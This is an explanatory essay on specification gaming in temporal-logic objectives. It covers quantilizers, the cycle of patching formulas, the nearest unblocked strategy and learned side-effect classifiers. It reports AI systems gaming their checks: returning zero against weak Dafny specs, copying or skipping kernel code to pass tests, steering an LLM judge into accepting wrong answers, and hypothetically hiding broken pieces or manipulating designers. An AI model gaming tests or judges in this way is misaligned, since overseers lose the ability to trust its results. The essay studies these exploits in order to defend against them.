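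Repetition weakens the guarantee. If the robot quantilizes each of ten steps separately with q = 0.5, a particular sequence of actions can become up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely as it would be among people. Quantilizing the whole errand at once limits the factor to 2. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and that their behavior depends heavily on the choice of base distribution. It also explains that quantilizers might avoid Armstrong's problem, in which a satisficer can meet its threshold by handing the task to a maximizer, because a quantilizer will seldom take that step if it is very unusual in the base distribution.

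*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) splits an agent's true performance into the reward the designer wrote down and an implicit part the designer left out. If the implicit part can only subtract from performance, and the demonstrations lose at most k to it on average, a quantilizer's expected performance is at least its expected written reward minus k/q. A missing prohibition fits this case, since breaking the vase makes a successful errand worse than its score under the formula. If the implicit part can add any amount to performance but subtract only a limited amount, the best guarantee comes from plain optimization or plain imitation. If it can add or subtract any amount, only imitation has a guarantee.

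Carey tested the idea on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards:

- A car between two hills should reach the finish line quickly, but its reward is how far right it is. The optimizer stayed on the right-hand hill.
- A one-legged robot should hop forward, but its reward is its forward lean. The optimizer leaned forward and fell over.
- A pinball player should score points without trapping the ball between two bumpers, but its reward is just the score. The optimizer trapped the ball.

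The quantilizers learned from between 380 and 3,835 recorded human attempts per task and beat the optimizers on true performance in all three tasks. A 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better than imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at the other two tasks. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. Carey points out that a trained quantilizer only approximates the ideal one and sees a sample of human attempts instead of the full distribution. The tasks used numerical rewards, so they don't show how well quantilizers work with logical formulas, where many attempts could share a score of 0 or 1, leaving little basis for ranking them.

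### When every policy ties

A defender of maximizing can reply that the pressure to take further precautions often disappears. In a small model without chance events, every plan that reaches the goal satisfies the formula with probability 1, so the robot gains nothing from further precautions. The set Π* used by Shah and colleagues then contains every successful plan.

This is an advantage only if the designer uses it. The formula doesn't choose between tied plans, so the choice depends on details such as the order in which a program lists its actions or the random numbers at the start of training. Preferring short plans isn't a safe tie-breaker either, since it led the earlier STRIPS planner through the vase. A secondary penalty would have prevented this without reducing the chance of delivery, and it can protect other facts that the formula omits in the same way when plans tie at 1.

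Some of these ties exist only in the model. If a designer leaves out flat batteries and collisions, all four parcel strategies satisfy the formula with probability 1, and minimizing changed facts selects the harmless route. If someone later adds the battery to make the model more realistic, the probabilities differ again and a maximizer goes back to the route that breaks the vase, even though the formula hasn't changed.

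When a goal has no time limit, a tiny risk at each step can lower the probability of satisfying it from 1 to 0. Littman and colleagues give an example with the formula `G good` and two actions, each of which keeps the agent in a good state with some probability per step. An action that never fails satisfies the formula with probability 1. An action that fails once in a million steps satisfies it with probability 0, because it is certain to fail eventually. If both actions can fail, they tie at 0, even if one fails a thousand times as often. A household rule with no end date, such as `G vase_intact`, could then give the robot no reason to be careful, since somebody will break the vase eventually.

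Their remedy, geometric LTL, gives each temporal operator a constant chance of expiring at every step. If "always" has a 10% chance of expiring per step, a failure rate of one in a thousand steps lowers the probability of satisfying the formula from 1 to about 0.99. Small differences in risk then produce small differences in value. Geometric LTL also lets a learner find a nearly optimal policy in a finite number of trials.

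### When the learner falls short

Real learners don't find the exact maximum, but this may not provide much protection. Shao observes that existing algorithms with optimality guarantees are impractical because they need too much data and it is unclear how to choose the settings their guarantees depend on. Shah and colleagues found that learned policies often ignore the formula altogether. In one of their test worlds, an agent has to visit red, yellow and green regions repeatedly while avoiding a blue one. It also earns reward for visiting small purple regions. The agent gets a signal for the formula only after a complete round of the colors, so an ordinary learner just visited the purple regions. Their method rewards partial progress through the formula's automaton, and in three continuous-control domains it outperformed earlier reward-shaping methods at finding policies that satisfy the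 formula and earn high reward.

These failures don't make harmless policies more likely, because an imperfect learner tends to find whatever is easy to learn. In the parcel house, driving straight down the hallway is easier to learn than steering round a vase and waiting for the resident. Carey's three optimizers were ordinary learning programs, and all of them exploited their misleading rewards. A learner that ignores the formula may also violate the clauses the author remembered to include, such as the ban on hitting people.

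Any protection that poor optimization provides also disappears as training improves. A robot may go round the vase after a short training run because it hasn't yet learned that driving through it is slightly more reliable. More training on the same formula could teach it to drive through. A designer who relies on observed behavior therefore has to check for new side effects after every round of training, even if the specification hasn't changed.

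## Finding exploits and patching the formula

Even when an author chooses the clauses and the threshold carefully, the first runs often show that something is missing. The author usually responds by running the planner in a simulator or in the house, watching what the robot does, and adding a clause, called a patch, against any unwanted behavior. The planner then optimizes the new formula, and the author repeats the process until they see nothing more to object to.

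If the planner maximizes satisfaction probability, the parcel errand takes three patches:

| Latest patch | What the planner chooses next | Satisfaction probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | Drive through the vase | 0.99 |
| `G vase_intact` | Lock the resident out | 0.98 |
| `G ¬door_locked` | Unplug the freezer | 0.97 |
| `G freezer_plugged` | Go round the vase and wait | 0.95 |

All three patches are correct, but the first two only replace one kind of harm with another. If the author tests the robot in the real house, the resident loses a vase, ten minutes and a freezer full of food. A simulator avoids these losses, but the author still has to notice each problem. An author who notices each one with probability 0.8 has only a 51% chance of reaching the harmless route. If the author misses one, the cycle stops early with a formula that seems finished.

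The number of patches depends on how many harmful strategies rank above the best harmless one. If a better battery raised the careful strategy's probability from 0.95 to 0.975, the author wouldn't need the third patch to get the careful strategy. A new ability that makes a harmful strategy more reliable has the opposite effect.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, argues that this pattern is a foreseeable problem for advanced AI. In its example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. At first the AI tells jokes and helps take out the garbage. Once it becomes capable enough, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers add a penalty for that, and the AI switches to cocaine. After further penalties, it plans to research a drug that isn't on the list of penalized drugs, then to build a machine that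 administers heroin, and then to pay people to administer it.

In general terms, the AI's utility function Uᵢ has an optimum Xᵢ that people dislike. They add a penalty Pᵢ, which gives a new function Uᵢ₊₁ whose optimum seems acceptable. Later the AI gains new options, and the optimum moves to Xᵢ₊₁, which is very similar to Xᵢ but just different enough to avoid the penalty.

Arbital expects this to happen when the AI searches for whatever best serves its goal, the environment is too complicated for people to describe every close alternative, and the AI has no exact criterion for what people value. Noughts and crosses is too simple to meet the second condition. If a player must avoid the center square, one can check the other eight and confirm that none is a disguised center. Chess is far more complicated, but it doesn't meet the third condition. A chess program has an exact definition of winning,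 so its programmers don't need an endless list of bad moves.

The planner's next strategy is the one with the next highest score, which need not resemble the last, as when it locks a door instead of breaking a vase. But similar strategies often work for the same reason and so have similar scores. If the robot could push the vase down the first stair without breaking it and deliver with probability 0.989, the planner would choose that over locking a door.

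Writers on AI alignment call a difficulty patch-resistant if they think simple fixes will mostly make it reappear elsewhere. The label doesn't mean the problem is unsolvable. For example, someone might believe that a goal covering everything people value would prevent most unblocked strategies, but that nobody yet knows how to write such a goal.

In the comments on the entry, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, largely agreed with the argument but doubted that it was a separate problem. He thought a system that maximizes an explicit goal minus some improvised penalties looked "totally doomed" for many reasons, so he expected sensible people to build something else. The reply was that advanced agents probably will maximize something over a rich set of options. This disagreement matters less for a planner that maximizes an LTL formula, because such a planner already has the design that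 both sides distrust.

### Why added clauses eventually run out of exploits

Formulas have a property that makes patching more hopeful than the heroin story. If φ is the current formula and ψ is a patch, every run that satisfies φ ∧ ψ also satisfies φ. For every policy π,

$$P(\pi \models \varphi \land \psi) \le P(\pi \models \varphi).$$

A patch therefore never improves a strategy's score. If there are N strategies and each patch reduces the current strategy's probability to zero, none are left after at most N patches. The happiness example avoids this limit because the AI keeps gaining new options.

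Unlike adding a clause to the formula, changing the rules of an environment changes what moves achieve, so it can make a previously poor strategy attractive. Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, designed fleets for a naval wargame. Fuel tenders had to stay behind the front line, so Eurisko used warships as tenders that could swap places with damaged ships. The organizers made swapping slower from 1982 on, but Lenat reported that the rule changes created more loopholes than they closed. In one, a damaged ship sank itself so that it wouldn't slow the fleet.

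The limit of N patches may not help much in practice. A robot that chooses among four actions in each of ten situations already has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 policies. If a software update adds an action, there are more policies, and the author has to search for exploits again.

A clause may also fail to exclude a harmful strategy, because it excludes runs rather than policies. Suppose that driving straight down the hallway breaks the vase on only 3% of errands, independently of whether the errand otherwise succeeds. The patch `G vase_intact` then reduces this strategy's satisfaction probability from 0.99 to 0.99 × 0.97, or about 0.96. The planner switches to locking the door and, after the second patch, to unplugging the freezer. After the third patch, it goes back to driving straight down the hallway, because 0.96 is still higher than 0.95. Adding the vase clause again would change nothing. The author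 has to set a separate limit on the probability of breaking the vase, or forbid the robot to drive close to it.

Patching converges quickly if there are few strategies and simulation takes little compute. It also helps if each patch covers a whole class of behavior. In the parcel house, one clause that limited changes in all three protected facts would have replaced the three patches. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, provides a real example. During training, an agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its answers. This led the judge, also a language model, to accept wrong answers. The researchers stopped the exploit by adding a style check that applied to every task.

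### Why testing the written clauses cannot find a missing one

A program can do some of the author's search for unwanted behavior, but it needs a criterion for what is unwanted. One technique, fuzzing, runs a system on many automatically varied inputs to make it fail. *No Attack Required* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies fuzzing to agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for jobs such as operating smart locks. The instructions include safety rules in ordinary English, such as that the agent must ask before it unlocks a door.

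The tool turns each rule into a forbidden pattern, such as a user's request leading to a deletion with no confirmation in between. It rewords harmless requests, runs them in a sandbox and searches the record of each run for the pattern. In 120 of 402 skills, the agent broke at least one of the skill's own rules. For 46 of those skills, another language model had rated all the rules as well written, so reading the rules would probably not have revealed the problem.

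The tool derives its patterns from the written rules, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it can't detect a missing rule. Similarly, a program that tests runs against `F delivered ∧ G ¬hit_person` never reports a broken vase, however many runs it tests, because the formula doesn't mention vases. A planner that maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula also chooses the strategy most likely to pass these tests.

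To reduce this problem, the tool applies a few general rules to every skill, covering actions such as deletion, remote execution and access to passwords. These rules can reveal an omission, but only in areas the tool's designers thought of. When Li and colleagues examined the violations by hand, they also found rules that were too narrow. For example, one skill required confirmation before adding a server but not before removing one.

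Criteria can also come from a collection of bad examples. *SpecRL* (2026) trains a language model to write Dafny specifications and rewards it for specifications strong enough to reject negative tests, which are examples of wrong behavior. For the parcel errand, someone would still have to supply a negative test, such as a recording of a run in which the vase breaks. If the formula accepts that run, it is missing a clause.

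### Successive exploits in recent systems

No study seems to have followed an LTL objective through several rounds of exploits and patches. The closest evidence comes from language models that write programs to satisfy formal specifications or pass tests.

Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a model to write Dafny programs, using the verifier's result as the reward. The average reward on validation tasks rose from 2.2% to 58.1% of the maximum. Tan inspected the model's answers to five of these tasks and found that it was exploiting weak specifications. In one task, the only postcondition was that the result must not be negative, so the model returned zero. The verifier correctly accepted this program because the specification omitted the actual task.

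Tan responded by filtering the training data, using a language model to rate how faithful, revealing and difficult each specification was. The filter kept 1,149 of the 2,334 tasks in a broader benchmark. In a new training run, the reward on held-out tasks peaked at 24.7% and ended at 9.7%. Since the filter also removed easy tasks, the difference from 58.1% doesn't measure how much of the original gain came from exploits. Tan reports one round of filtering, so it is also unclear whether new exploits replaced the old ones. *ExVerus* (2026) also found weak specifications in another verification dataset, where many tasks had preconditions and postconditions that were trivially true.

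Models that write fast programs for graphics processors provide clearer examples of one exploit following another. In *Kevin* (2025), a small model often copied the reference program it was supposed to improve. The researchers switched to a stronger model, which sometimes optimized only the simple operations and left the expensive ones to an existing library. They then gave zero reward to any answer that used the library's functions for these operations.

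*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six kinds of exploit, several of them similar. For example, one program runs custom code but ignores the result, while another includes custom code but never runs it. A patch that requires the code to run would stop only the second. The paper doesn't report the order in which these exploits appeared. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for GPU kernels, rejected 589 submissions (14.5% of the total) for exploits. The most common type accounted for 259 of them, so blocking only that type would have missed more than half. *CUDA-L1* (2025) concludes from its training runs that exploits "cannot be anticipated prior to training".

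Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, automated the patch cycle. They first looked for exploits in 1,968 computer tasks and found them in 323. Their loop then assigns three roles:

1. A hacker tries to pass a task's tests without doing the task.
2. If it succeeds, a fixer patches the tests to reject that exploit.
3. A solver does the task honestly. If the patched tests reject its solution, the loop discards the patch.

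The hacker then attacks the new tests. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) uses a similar loop and adds a judge that checks whether a successful attempt was an exploit, so the fixer doesn't patch against legitimate work.

Zhong and colleagues ran their loop with a relatively weak model, Gemini 3 Flash, and then used stronger models to attack the patched tests. On KernelBench, a set of graphics-processor tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's attack success rate fell from 76% to 0% by the eighth round. On 77 command-line tasks from Terminal Bench, it fell only from 39% to 17%. All the KernelBench tasks they used share tests, so a patch for one task can protect the rest. The final tests for the task they evaluated included patches from 13 other tasks and none from that task itself. Terminal Bench tasks have more varied tests and exploits, which probably explains some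 of the difference.

The fixer couldn't patch some omissions. One task requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but the tests can't distinguish this from ordinary deletion. No one can patch these tests without a new source of information, just as no one can patch a formula to forbid scratches on the floor until it has a proposition for them.

A cycle can also stop too early because the search for exploits is weak. With access to the test code, the hacker was still finding new exploits on KernelBench when the experiment ended after 14 rounds. In a version with neither this access nor shared patches, it ran out after two rounds. Claude Opus 4.7 then attacked the patched tests and succeeded 61% of the time, the same rate as before patching. An author who sees no new exploits may therefore need a better search before calling the formula finished.

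### When a patch blocks the task

The argument that patching must end assumes that the author only adds clauses. But patches can also be too strict. In the parcel house, the clause `G ¬door_locked` is false whenever the resident locks the hallway door at night, so no controller can guarantee it. Suppose the author relaxes it to

`G (door_locked → night)`.

The author's relaxed clause again allows the robot to lock the resident out on night errands, an exploit that an earlier patch had closed. With the vase and the freezer protected, this is again the best strategy, at 0.98 against 0.95 for the harmless route. If the author restores the original clause, the specification becomes unrealizable again, and the cycle can continue forever.

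The author can prevent this loop by keeping a collection of every run that people have rejected, as recommended for repairs, and refusing any relaxation that allows one of them. The formula can still become weaker or stronger, but the collection only grows, and it can't grow forever if there are finitely many possible runs. The author may find that no realizable formula rejects every run in the collection. People then have to decide which harm to accept.

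The KernelBench experiment shows how much relaxing the tests can matter. To save time, Zhong and colleagues used a single reference program as the solver. That program didn't use a standard method for loading custom code, so the loop accepted patches that blocked this method along with the exploits. The researchers later had the fixer relax the final tests to admit legitimate programs, and applied the same relaxation to earlier rounds. The table gives the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

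| Version of the tests | Legitimate attempts accepted | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 76% |
| Round 5, as patched | 0% | 0% |
| Round 5, relaxed | 98% | 61% |
| Round 8, as patched | 0% | 0% |
| Round 8, relaxed | 98% | 0% |

In round 5, the patches stopped attacks only by rejecting everything, and the relaxation let most of the attacks through again along with the legitimate programs. By round 8, the other patches were strong enough that the same relaxation was safe. The round 5 result depended on the attacker, though, since Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 2% of its attacks both before and after the relaxation.

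The loop corrected the problem by itself in round 11, when a fixer tested a typical legitimate program and narrowed the patch that blocked it. In the next two rounds, the loop copied the broad patch back from other tasks, and the tests again rejected every legitimate program. An author should therefore also keep a varied set of acceptable runs and check that each patch still allows them. For the parcel robot, these could include an errand on a dark evening and one where the resident locks a door.

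### Learning from patches and labelled runs

Stuart Armstrong has proposed that an agent should generalize from patches instead of treating each as a separate prohibition. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its designer forbids breaking white vases. The robot then breaks a blue vase and later a red one, and the designer adds a patch each time. The robot should infer that the patches have a common purpose and stop breaking vases altogether. Armstrong hoped that a varied enough set of patches would even let an agent infer quite different restrictions, such as not imprisoning children.

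In practice, an author would probably write `G vase_intact` after the first accident, without mentioning the vase's color. It is harder to decide which generalization the agent should choose, because the patches about vases fit "don't break vases", "don't break anything fragile" and "don't do anything that makes the designer add a patch". An agent that learned the last one could comply by hiding the broken pieces. Armstrong asked whether an agent might learn to manipulate people instead of learning what they want.

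Low, Kumar and Sanner (2023), in *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories*, replace patches with labelled examples. They argue that temporal-logic methods require the designer to specify safety criteria in advance, which isn't feasible for side effects that nobody modeled. Their method only requires someone to label complete runs as having no, mild or severe side effects.

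A recurrent neural network, which reads a run step by step and retains information about earlier steps, learns to predict these labels. The planner then maximizes its ordinary reward subject to a limit on the predicted probability of each kind of side effect. During training, a multiplier raises the penalty for side effects while the policy exceeds the limit. Because the network and the environment model are both differentiable, the method can calculate which actions in a run contributed most to the predicted side effect and adjust them.

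Low and colleagues tested the recurrent classifier in two domains:

- In a navigation task, the agent could pass through a dirty zone for one step without causing a side effect. Two or three steps counted as mild, and four or more as severe.
- In a heating task, one room was a server room that had to stay below 21 °C, which the designer of the task supposedly didn't know. One step above this temperature was harmless, but two or more in a row caused a side effect.

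The target was to avoid side effects in 95% of runs. An ordinary learner caused them in nearly every navigation run and always missed the target in the heating task. The new method almost always met the target in navigation, and most of its training runs in the heating task ended with a safe policy.

The researchers also tried a simpler classifier on two grid-world tasks, where each side effect depended on a single action. They scored a mild side effect as 5 and a severe one as 10. The average score was 0.30 in a box-pushing task and 2.97 in a driving task, compared with 0.76 and 8.24 for an earlier method. The driving scores varied widely, so that comparison is less certain.

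Their objection to temporal logic is about knowledge rather than what formulas can express. Once somebody knows about the server room, a short clause is enough to forbid two hot steps in a row:

`G ¬(server_room_hot ∧ X server_room_hot)`

Like patching, the classifier needs examples of a bad behavior before it can prevent that behavior. Its advantage is that people can recognize a bad run even when they can't state what is wrong with it. However, the two main experiments each used close to 200,000 labelled runs. A program could apply the labels because the researchers had defined the side effects themselves. At ten seconds per run, a person would need more than 550 hours to label the runs for one experiment.

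The classifier can also be exploited. It was about 99% accurate, but optimizing against it can steer a planner toward harmful runs among the 1% that it misclassifies. Low and colleagues measured how often side effects actually occurred, and their good results suggest that this was not a serious problem in these domains. They propose updating the classifier as people collect more data, so designers could correct such mistakes by adding labels.

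*Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues) uses a classifier that is closer to a formula. The classifier is a finite-state controller, which has a small number of internal states and moves between them according to the propositions true at each step. At the end of a run, it predicts how severe the side effects were. It resembles the automaton that a program would build from an LTL formula, except that its transitions come from labelled runs and include probabilities.

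In one task, an agent pushes a box across a room with a rug. Dirtying up to a quarter of the rug is a mild side effect, and dirtying more is severe. A controller with eight nodes learned to classify runs with 91% accuracy from 75 examples. In a driving task, where an autonomous car could splash pedestrians by driving fast through puddles, a controller with seven nodes reached 89% accuracy from 300 examples.

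The planner combines the controller with the MDP, as an LTL planner adds an automaton's state to its model. It then limits side effects while keeping the loss of performance on the main task within a set limit. Without this method, 95% of box-pushing runs and every driving run caused severe side effects. With a 20% limit on performance loss, both rates fell to zero. With a 15% limit, the planner found no solution for box pushing, so a learned constraint can make a task impossible, as a written clause can.

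These controllers need far fewer examples than the recurrent network, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. Like formulas, they depend on the designer's propositions, so they can't detect a scratched floor if no proposition covers it.
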